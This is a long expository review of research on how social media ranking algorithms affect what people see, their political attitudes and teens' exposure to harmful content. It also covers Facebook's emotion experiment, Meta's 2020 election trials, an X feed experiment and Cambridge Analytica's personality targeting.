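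A feed's ranking can also be unrelated to people's values rather than opposed to them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants ranked posts by values they had chosen, and the resulting order had no correlation with the order in their engagement-based feeds.

### Following, seeing and watching

Studies of echo chambers and filter bubbles often seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Suppose a woman follows 70 accounts from her own side of politics and 30 from the other. Her feed shows her 100 political posts, 60 of them from her own side. She clicks on 30 of those 60 and on 4 of the other 40.

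| What the researcher counts | Own side | Other side | Own side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts she follows | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Posts she sees | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Posts she clicks on | 30 | 4 | 88% |

Three researchers could study the same user and correctly reach different conclusions, because each measures something different. One who studies her network would find a moderate echo chamber. One who compares her feed with her network would conclude that the algorithm broadens her view. One who studies her clicks would find that she reads almost nothing from the other side.

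In 2015 three Facebook researchers, Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, published a study in *Science* that used the company's records to follow news through each of these stages for 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics. If liberals had received political news from people chosen at random, about 45% of it would have come from the other side, compared with 24% of the stories their friends shared. For conservatives the figures were 40% and 35%. Ranking then reduced the relative chance of seeing an opposing story by 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives, and users' own clicking reduced it by 6% and 17%. Friends' sharing therefore narrowed liberals' news far more than the algorithm did, while conservatives' own clicking narrowed theirs the most.

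A larger study in *Science*, by Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2023), used records from 208 million American adults around the 2020 election. Audiences for political news were divided by ideology in what Facebook could have shown them, more divided in what they saw, and most divided in what they clicked on or shared. Pages and groups contributed more to the division than friends did. A substantial set of news sources had an almost entirely conservative audience, while no equally large set had such a liberal one. Most of the stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had rated false circulated in this conservative segment.

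The increase from what was available to what people saw is not due to the algorithm alone, because people also choose how long to scroll and which groups to visit. The Knight version of Milli and colleagues' paper summarises a direct comparison with a chronological feed, in which Facebook's ranking added political content from both sides but more from the user's own. On Twitter, the larger increase was in content from the other side. A finding about filter bubbles on one platform therefore may not hold on another.

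### Two sets of YouTube studies

YouTube became the standard example of algorithmic radicalisation in the late 2010s, when critics claimed that it led viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) examined this claim using 100,000 test accounts. They found that recommendations matched an account's politics, and that the match grew closer as the account followed the recommendations. They also found that right-leaning accounts received more recommendations from problematic channels.

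Studies of real viewers found that, on average, their viewing of radical channels didn't increase over months or during a session, and that it closely correlated with what they read elsewhere online. In a study of 1,181 Americans, Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) found that viewers often reached extremist channels through subscriptions or links from other sites. Fewer than 1% of the participants accounted for about 80% of the time spent on these channels.

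Neither kind of study can isolate the effect of the recommender. Suppose 40% of the videos a man watches on YouTube are far-right, while a test account with the same history gets 25% by always accepting the recommendations. The man would have watched less far-right material if he had done the same, but researchers who audited only test accounts would blame the algorithm for the 25%.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, made that comparison directly. They took the real viewing histories of 125 people, most of them heavy viewers of far-right channels, from a panel of American web users. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched in reality. The others followed recommendations, choosing the top video in the sidebar,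 a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and calculated:

user's preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the recommendation-following bot watched

Under all three rules, people chose videos that were more partisan than those YouTube offered them. The difference was small for centrists and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. When a bot with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, although a few remained on the homepage after 90.

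This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender doesn't push people towards extremes in a single sitting. The result applies only to the system in use after 2019, when YouTube reduced recommendations of what it called borderline content. The bots also compressed months of desktop viewing into two or three days.

The calculation also counts everything the person went on to watch as their own preference. If earlier recommendations had given a man his taste for far-right videos, that taste would still count as his own, and the recommender would look moderate by comparison. Hosseinmardi and colleagues can therefore show that the recommender moderated existing tastes, but not that it had no part in forming them. Theory suggests that a system that optimizes for long-term results could benefit from slow changes of this kind.

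### Recent elections

In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest published audit of TikTok during the 2024 American election, using 21 new test accounts a week for 27 weeks. They made the accounts appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Partisan accounts played up to 400 videos from one side on the first day, then whatever TikTok recommended for the next six days. Of 567 runs, 323 were complete enough to use.

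Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did from theirs, while the Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Videos attacking the other party accounted for most of the imbalance, which appeared in all three states and persisted after the researchers allowed for likes, views, shares, comments and followers. These measures don't include watch time, which TikTok's system also predicts. If viewers watched Republican attacks for longer, a politically neutral algorithm would favour those videos. The researchers could classify only the videos with English transcripts, about 23% of the total, although these resembled a sample of the rest.

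*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) tested X with 120 accounts, divided equally into left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced and neutral groups. According to the summary of this audit in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), right-leaning accounts gained most when X recommended posts from accounts a user did not follow. In a separate 2023 experiment, X's algorithm showed people more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia (2026).

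Unlike most people, the test accounts on X followed only news outlets and political figures or organisations. Two German studies from 2026 show how much this can affect the results. Before the state election in Saxony-Anhalt, the campaign group Global Witness ran eight test accounts on TikTok, and seven of them saw more right-wing posts than left-wing ones. In *TikTok vor der Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt*, written for the fact-checking site Mimikama, Wannenmacher (2026) found an arithmetical error in the group's report and questioned what it had counted as right-wing.

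For *Der Siegmund-Faktor* (2026), the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research centre, collected the TikTok histories of 340 people in Saxony-Anhalt and Berlin. In the two weeks before their elections, these people watched 572,506 videos, of which only 1,388 (0.2%) came from party accounts. That is about four videos per person, and roughly half of the participants saw none. Ulrich Siegmund, a politician from the far-right AfD, received 53% of the views of the party's accounts. The figures leave out political videos from everyone else, so total exposure to politics was higher. A feed can favour one side even if most users see few political videos, and its effect on an election depends on both the slant and the number of videos seen.

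### Self-harm and eating-disorder videos

Auditors of harmful content usually test how quickly a feed responds when a young user lingers on such content. The Wall Street Journal ran an early test of this kind in 2021. One of its bots paused on sad videos and skipped most others. After 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression.

In 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened accounts as 13-year-olds in four countries and briefly paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health. The first video about suicide appeared within 2.6 minutes and the first about eating disorders within eight. Amnesty International's 2023 tests made a better comparison, between teenage accounts with and without an interest in mental health. After five or six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to the accounts with that interest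 were about mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times the volume shown to the others.

TikTok objected that such accounts don't behave like real people, who have varied interests. This is the weaker of its two objections. Few teenagers linger on every sad video, but a depressed one might come close, and those are the teenagers people worry about. An average across all users could hide what the feed showed them. TikTok also complained that the Center hadn't separated harmful videos from helpful ones, such as videos about recovery from an eating disorder. This is a good objection, because a count that includes recovery videos can't show how much harmful material a child would see.

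In May 2024 TikTok tightened its rules on disordered eating and restricted such content in the "For You" feeds of under-18s, according to *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024). Later audits have cast doubt on how well teenagers' accounts protect them. Xue, Corso and colleagues classified more than 7,000 videos in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) and found little difference between those shown to youth and adult accounts, though they call the results preliminary.

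*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports a test in France, Italy and Sweden with accounts set to ages 13, 16, 19 and 40. Between 9% and 44% of the videos were harmful before the accounts had searched for anything. When they searched for harmful terms, the share was 35–56%, but their feeds then returned to about the starting level. Searching alone didn't lead the feeds to keep showing more harmful videos, whereas lingering on videos did in the earlier tests. An AI model labelled the videos, and the starting rate of up to 44% may mean it used a broad definition of harm.

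Patients' reports suggest that real users are exposed to such content too. *AutoLike* cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian eating-disorder centre for children and adolescents. In it, 43% said TikTok had shown them unsolicited content that presented eating disorders as a lifestyle choice, and 59% said TikTok content had lowered their self-esteem. An audit can check for exposure, but an audit that uses bots can't measure an effect on self-esteem. Even a complete record of what a real teenager saw wouldn't show how she would have felt with a different feed.

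## Experiments that change the feed

To find out how a different feed would have affected people's feelings, researchers have to give different feeds to groups that are otherwise alike. Assigning the feeds at random makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference too large to be chance is due to the feed. Facebook had run such tests for years before it published one about emotions in 2014, and many users were appalled to learn that they might have been in it.

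### Facebook's emotion experiment

Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. Software labelled a friend's post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. It then hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another, while comparison groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. The researchers counted the emotional words in the users' own posts that week.

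People who saw fewer positive posts used roughly one fewer positive word per thousand, and their use of negative words rose slightly. Hiding negative posts had the reverse effect. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which only an enormous sample could have detected. Word counts are also a doubtful measure of mood, since someone whose friends are all sharing bad news may hold back a joke out of tact.

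Nobody had asked these users for permission. Facebook maintained that they had agreed by accepting its data policy when they joined. *PNAS*, which published the study, later issued a formal expression of concern about consent. *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research*, written by journal editors, describes the same questions they had already faced in other studies, including how far people knew that researchers might use their data.

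Facebook's defenders replied that the company constantly altered users' feeds to raise engagement without asking them, so it made little sense to object only to the test it had published. That is true, but it is equally a reason to object to the unpublished tests. An average effect of 0.02 SD also gives little reassurance about users who were already depressed, many of whom were bound to be in a random sample of this size. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that platforms still routinely run large experiments and seldom disclose them. The academics who ran the later trials recruited volunteers.

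### Meta's 2020 election trials

The best-known of these trials took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta paid for them and supplied the data, but the academics had the final say over the papers, and Meta could not block any results. The ranking trials ran from 24 September to 23 December. Other trials in the project removed political advertisements or paid people to deactivate their accounts.

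Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, some of whom got a chronological feed. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less content that was uncivil and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their affective polarization, views on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

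A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. If incivility and misinformation both make people more hostile, a feed with less of one and more of the other could leave hostility unchanged. A contributor to Tech Policy Press objected that a chronological feed isn't a reasonable alternative because it doesn't limit the reach of accounts that post constantly.

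A second trial, with about 23,000 Facebook users, removed all reshared posts from some participants' feeds. According to an announcement from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), these people saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less. Their political attitudes didn't change, but they knew less about the news. More of the reshared content had come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. This is compatible with Facebook's internal finding that misinformation was unusually common among reshares, because it could be unusually common and still make up a minority of them.

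In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of echo chambers by having Facebook lower the ranking of content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups for some of their 23,377 participants. The control group saw an average of 267 posts a day, of which 143 (54%) came from like-minded sources. The treated group saw 255, of which 92 (36%) did. Opposing sources filled only part of the gap, rising from 21% to 28%, while sources with no clear leaning rose from 26% to 36%. The treated group reacted to and commented on the like-minded posts they did see at a higher rate than the control group.

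Nyhan and colleagues measured eight political attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. Seven moved by 0.03 SD or less. The eighth, which concerned votes and opinions of candidates, moved 0.056 SD towards the party line. Critics of echo chambers would predict the opposite, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of the eight. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as people with strong ideologies or poor digital skills, and none of these 272 estimates was significant.

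One reason for the null result may be that only about 7% of what the typical user saw on Facebook was political. If the same share applied to the like-minded posts in the trial, the treatment reduced political posts from the user's own side from about ten a day to six. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content because they thought it would be unethical to increase it, and they warn that an increase might have had a larger effect.

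### The emergency measures

Meta changed the ordinary feed while the academics were using it as their comparison. Around the 2020 election, it made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate set of Meta's data to estimate the effect of these changes. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

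Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological share is set at 100, the algorithmic share was about 59. If the emergency measures cut the algorithmic share by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76). The measures would then explain a little under half of the gap, and Facebook's normal algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the measures covered only part of the trial. A surge of false election claims may also have hidden some of the measures' effect.

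The implications for political attitudes are harder to work out. If the measures made the normal feed calmer, the trial compared a chronological feed with an unusually mild algorithm, and its null result may not apply to the feed people had before or afterwards. In the trial of like-minded sources, the researchers measured attitudes only after the election.

*Science* printed the criticism in September 2024 alongside an editorial called "Context matters in social media". Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the project's original papers explicitly mentioned the measures and that the academics relied on Meta's own classifiers. Meta could not suppress a result, but it could change the feed that the academics were studying. The details of most of the 63 changes are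 still not public.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran their experiment without X's help. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers paid people to use one or the other. They recruited 4,965 active American users and randomly assigned each to a feed for about seven weeks that summer. Before the trial, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest of each group kept their original feed, so the trial could measure the effects of switching in each direction.

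| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| People who switched | 580 | 1,841 |
| People who stayed as they were | 626 | 1,918 |
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative opinions on policy and news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 SD (not significant) | +0.01 SD (not significant) |

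A shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of conservatism to about the 55th. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched the algorithm on thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't. Those who switched it on were also more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively (41% versus 33%). The effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

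The direction of the effect matches what the algorithm showed people. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 15% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11%, compared with 27%.

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse any of these effects. The trial was large enough to detect a reversal, because the group that could switch the algorithm off was three times as large as the group that could switch it on. Allowing for the margin of error, the reported figures imply an effect between about −0.03 and +0.06 SD, which excludes a leftward shift of 0.12 SD.

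### Why the direction of the switch matters

Gauthier and colleagues think much of the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. Suppose a man's chronological feed contains 50 posts a day from friends and a newspaper. He switches on the algorithm, enjoys a post from a political activist and follows the activist, who posts 20 times a day. When he switches back to the chronological feed, he still follows the activist, so he now gets 70 posts a day, 20 of them from the activist.

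The data partly fit this explanation. Of the people who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not, though this comparison relied on the small minority who had installed a browser extension. People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts.

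But nobody in the trial switched the algorithm on and then off again, which would have directly tested whether its influence lasts. Only about four people in a hundred followed a conservative account when they otherwise wouldn't have, while seven in a hundred changed their view of Zelensky, so some of the seven were probably responding to posts in the algorithmic feed itself. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may also differ in character from the other group, and so react differently when the algorithm returns. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they accept that they can't rule out unrecorded ones.

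Even so, the result changes what one can conclude from Meta's chronological trial. Its participants already had Facebook and Instagram accounts and kept the friends, pages and groups they had gathered under the algorithm. Solomon Messing of New York University noted in a letter to *Science* that Facebook's recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarize people's networks. If so, one would expect a null result from switching the ranking off whether the algorithm had never affected participants or had already polarized their networks.

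This argument explains less well why the trial of like-minded sources found no measurable effect, because in that trial Facebook pushed down posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow. The reduction was only about a third, however. X in 2023 was also more political than Facebook, so its algorithm had more opportunity to change political opinions.

The X trial is the clearest case of a deployed algorithm changing people's political opinions. It is less clear whether this counts as manipulation. X gained engagement, but nobody has shown that its ranking system was rewarded for changing opinions, and a shift to the right isn't a harm in itself.

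### Half an hour of slanted videos

A single sitting might have little effect if an algorithm works partly by changing whom people follow. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, people watched a first video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. One version of the system recommended three videos from the same side of the issue as the last one watched and one from the other side, while the second version recommended two from each side.

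The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that a feed leads people to ever more extreme material. Some participants got a sequence of videos that grew more extreme, and others got one that stayed at the same level. Altogether, 8,883 people took part.

Liu and colleagues found that the slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. The videos themselves could have an effect, since the choice of first video influenced moderates.

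The difference in exposure was small, however. After a like-minded first video, someone who chose the next four at random would have watched, on average, about 2.5 like-minded videos out of the four with the slanted recommendations and 2 with the balanced ones. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a few vulnerable people. Their results count against the claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalise ordinary viewers quickly and in large numbers.

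*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes another controlled experiment, in which personalised rankings that reward engagement divided audiences further and led people to more extreme material. This does not contradict the findings of Liu and colleagues, because the experiment measured only what people consumed, while Liu and colleagues also measured what people came to believe.

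### Turning hostility up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, later published in *Science*), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues varied how hostile the posts were instead of which side they came from. Their browser extension intercepted the "For You" feed on X, and a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. About one post in ten expressed at least four of these attitudes and was counted as hostile.

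The team recruited 1,256 American partisans in the summer of 2024 and ran two parallel trials. In one, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed, and people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, it added hostile posts from the participant's own side, and people saw 23% more. Hancock, who had worked on Facebook's emotion experiment, was also on this team. Unlike in that experiment, the participants had agreed to take part.

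After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on the 100-point thermometer, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first and 0.2 to 4.8 for the second. They are more convincing together because they came from different people and went in opposite directions, as predicted. Participants knew they were in a study, but three-quarters said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

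The extension also placed short questions in the feed. When people answered them, their anger was about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale with fewer hostile posts and 5 points higher with more. Sadness changed by about 4 points. But the day after the trial ended, people reported how often they had felt various emotions over the previous week, and the groups didn't differ significantly. A hostile feed apparently makes people angrier while they read it, but the trial found no sign of a lasting change in mood.

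Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and suggest that platforms could reduce hostility with little loss of engagement, but their trial was too small to settle this. With fewer hostile posts, the rate of likes was 4.15% instead of 4.96%, and the rate of reposts was 0.46% instead of 0.74%. These differences could be due to chance, but a company would care very much about them if they were real. In a separate field experiment that hid toxic posts, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that engagement fell.

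### Five rankings for six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was large and long enough for this question. Stray and colleagues recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension gave each of them either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives ranked posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning higher, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. The third added posts that defied political stereotypes, such as those by liberals taking a conservative position. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from 95 reputable outlets across the political spectrum.

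All five estimates pointed towards less affective polarization, and two were individually significant. The ranking that also lowered outrage reduced polarization by 0.042 SD, and adding news reduced it by 0.044 SD. The overall fall was 0.027 SD. Part of it came from people feeling warmer towards the other party, and part from their feeling less warm towards their own, which most people wouldn't consider an improvement.

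The effect is small and could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, and if none had changed, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation because the five rankings agreed, but they shared a control group, so an odd result there would have affected all five comparisons.

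Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. So a platform's existing algorithm doesn't necessarily maximise the time people spend there, and changing it can occasionally benefit both the company and its users. However, an index of users' good experiences on the platforms fell slightly, by 0.04 SD, mainly because of the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these may have displaced posts people valued.

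The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, empathy towards the other party or support for partisan violence. Even the people who got extra news didn't know significantly more about current events. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

### The effects on one scale

Piccardi and colleagues' main result was a 2.1-degree effect on people's ratings of the other party. This is about 0.1 SD if those ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, which is a rough assumption.

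| Experiment | Length | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, fewer positive or negative posts | 1 week | Emotional words in users' own posts | 0.02 SD at most |
| Nyhan and colleagues, fewer like-minded sources | 3 months | Affective polarization | Within 0.03 SD of zero |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | 7 weeks | Conservative opinions | +0.12 SD |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | 7 weeks | Conservative opinions | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
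| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 1 week | Warmth towards the other party | About +0.1 SD |
| Stray and colleagues, five new rankings | Up to 6 months | Affective polarization | −0.03 SD |

None of these effects is large. Stray and colleagues' rankings reduced partisan hostility by 1.5 degrees, compared with an average of 5.4 degrees for other interventions, mostly one-off exercises, in a review they cite. But the effects of a single exercise may fade, and a platform can apply a ranking to everyone and keep it running.

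Changing how hostile a feed is seems to have more consistent effects than changing which political side its content comes from. Changing the side had no measurable effects in the trial of like-minded sources or the experiment with an imitation YouTube. Two earlier experiments that exposed people to opposing views had conflicting results. Ro'ee Levy found that subscribing to news outlets from the other side slightly reduced polarization, while Christopher Bail and colleagues found that seeing opposing views on Twitter could increase it.

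In Milli and colleagues' audit of X, the share of political posts that were hostile to the writer's opponents was about a fifth higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, close to the 23% that Piccardi and colleagues added in their trial. If the measures are comparable, switching on X's algorithm should make people a couple of degrees colder towards the other party, yet Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization. It is unclear why. The algorithm also adds a good deal of entertainment, which may dilute the hostility, or Piccardi and colleagues' smaller, shorter trial may have overestimated the effect.

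On mental health, the two longer trials that measured wellbeing found no significant effect. Both studied adults, and the average participant in the X trial was about 50, so they provide little information about teenagers.

### What trials of individuals miss

Almost everyone in these trials had already used social media, so the trials measure the effect of a few more weeks or months with a different feed. Years of exposure could have a much larger effect, or one that levels off early. Stray and colleagues think six months was long enough for people to adjust to a new ranking, because industry experience suggests that this takes about three months. That may be right for habits of use, but people's choices of whom to follow, or their loyalty to a party, could take far longer to change. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between new and long-standing Facebook users, which is weak evidence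 against a slow build-up, but they still recommend longer trials and trials with new users.

People also influence each other. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in America in 2020, about 10,000 for every participant in the trial of like-minded sources. Participants' friends still had the ordinary feed, shared what they found there and argued about it in person. Changing everyone's feed would affect these friends too.

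Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a new ranking directly lowers each person's hostility by 0.03 SD, and a fall in the hostility of the people around them lowers it by a further 40% of that fall. The changes then feed back on each other:

total effect = 0.03 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.05 SD

A trial of scattered individuals would detect only the 0.03. If the figure were 80% instead of 40%, the total would be 0.15. Nobody knows the true figure, and it could be negative if people react against their neighbours' views. Stray and colleagues expect it to be positive, because related experiments suggest that less polarized users share less polarizing posts.

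Politicians and publishers also adapt to the feed. European parties told Facebook they had done so after its 2018 ranking change. But a trial of 9,386 people using a browser extension is too small to make politicians change their campaigns. If a large platform rewarded constructive posts for everyone, some producers would probably become more constructive, while others would learn to present the same attacks as compassion. The trial can't capture either response, so it could underestimate or overestimate the effect of a platform-wide change.

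To measure these effects, researchers would have to randomise whole communities or persuade a platform to change its ranking in some regions before others. Condom-Tibau and colleagues see an opportunity in networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build feeds and moderation tools for real users without the company's permission. But Bluesky is much smaller than Facebook, and many of its users joined to get away from feeds like X's.

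## Experiments on targeted and political advertising

Much of the fear that advertisers could use social media feeds to manipulate voters goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked with Donald Trump's election campaign and filed for bankruptcy in May 2018. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, said the company harvested millions of people's Facebook profiles and built models to "target their inner demons", as Verdict reported.

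### Cambridge Analytica's data and methods

Cambridge Analytica's profiles came from a personality survey. According to *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a complaint by the FTC, the American consumer protection regulator, participants earned a few dollars for answering questions and letting an app collect their Facebook "likes". Aleksandr Kogan, the psychologist who ran the app, used their answers to train a model that predicted personality from likes alone. At the time, Facebook also allowed apps to collect data about users' friends, so roughly 260,000 participants gave Kogan access to data about 50–65 million other people. The model could score these people's personalities without surveying them.

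Half the participants at first refused to share their data. The app then displayed a promise not to download their names or anything else that identified them, but it collected their Facebook IDs. The FTC later ruled that the company had deceived users.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), seized the company's computers and tried to reconstruct what it had done. The company had claimed in its marketing to have "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults. An incomplete list of its files from 2015 included about 3,000 items of consumer data on each of 100 million people, 550 more on each of 160 million, and 580 Facebook likes and personality measures on each of 30 million. At most 30 million people could have appeared in all of these files, which would have given the company about 4,130 data points on each of them.

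Cambridge Analytica's methods were ordinary, in that staff mostly used free, widely available software and tried different models until one predicted well. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data, and it found internal messages in which employees doubted them. It could not establish which Facebook data, if any, were used in a particular campaign's advertisements. It also did not find that the company took part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early work on membership data from UKIP, a party that wanted to leave the EU.

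In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary committee that had questioned the ICO criticized the regulator's letter as narrow. The letter left out, for example, a Channel 4 News report that the Trump campaign had tried to deter African-Americans from voting. The criticism is fair, but it isn't evidence that personality scores changed anyone's vote.

### Matching advertisements to personality

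Personality targeting might still work if done more carefully. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested it in three real Facebook campaigns. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, but it did let them select people by their likes, which correlated with personality. For instance, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

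The researchers first advertised a beauty retailer to women, writing one set of advertisements for extraverts and another for introverts, and showed each set to both groups. They then did the same for a crossword app, with advertisements written for people high or low in openness to experience, which is roughly a preference for novelty over convention. Finally, they promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who turned out to be introverted, and compared the company's usual excitable message with one about winding down after a hard day.

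| Campaign | People reached | Response | Matched, per 100,000 reached | Mismatched or standard, per 100,000 reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | 3,129,993 | Purchases | 15 | 10 |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | Installs | 661 | 507 |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | Installs | 374 | 324 |

The matched beauty advertisements produced 54% more purchases, but that is only about five more for every 100,000 women. They got no more clicks than the mismatched ones. With the crossword app, the whole gain came from people low in openness. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after seeing the mismatched advertisement (0.54% against 0.48%), though this could be chance. In the puzzle campaign, the gentler message might have been better for everyone, although further analysis by Matz and colleagues suggests that this wasn't the whole explanation.

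They consider their estimates conservative because they judged each person by a single like. A model that used someone's full history could presumably match messages more accurately.

### Why platform tests can mislead

Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but Facebook chose which members of each audience saw each advertisement. Other researchers objected that this makes the effect of personalisation hard to measure, as *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) notes. If Facebook showed the matched versions to people who were already more likely to buy, those versions would have led to more sales even if the wording had no effect.

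*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) explains the problem using the example of a landscaper who wants to know whether to advertise attractive gardens or water conservation. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Advertisement | Response among nature lovers | Response among others | Nature lovers' share of viewers | Overall response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive gardens | 4% | 2% | 20% | 2.4% |
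| Water conservation | 3% | 1% | 80% | 2.6% |

The advertisement about attractive gardens does better with both groups, but the one about water does better overall in the test because the algorithm showed it mostly to nature lovers, who are more likely to respond to anything this landscaper advertises.

Platforms' A/B tests of advertisements are only partly randomised. Chance decides which advertisement each user is eligible to see, but the delivery algorithm then picks the eligible users who seem most likely to respond. Braun and Schwartz encountered this when they tested recruitment advertisements for the City of Detroit. They asked Facebook to target everyone aged 18 to 40 near the city. Women made up 52% of those who saw advertisements for a domestic violence officer, but 47% of those who saw advertisements featuring a male patrol officer. A gap of that size would be easy to correct for,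 but Facebook also selects people by characteristics it doesn't report to advertisers.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, all but one of whom work for Meta, measured how common this is in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025). They compared the audiences in 181,890 Meta A/B tests from spring 2025 on age, gender, activity and the 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise a user's interests. The audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations in 22% of these comparisons.

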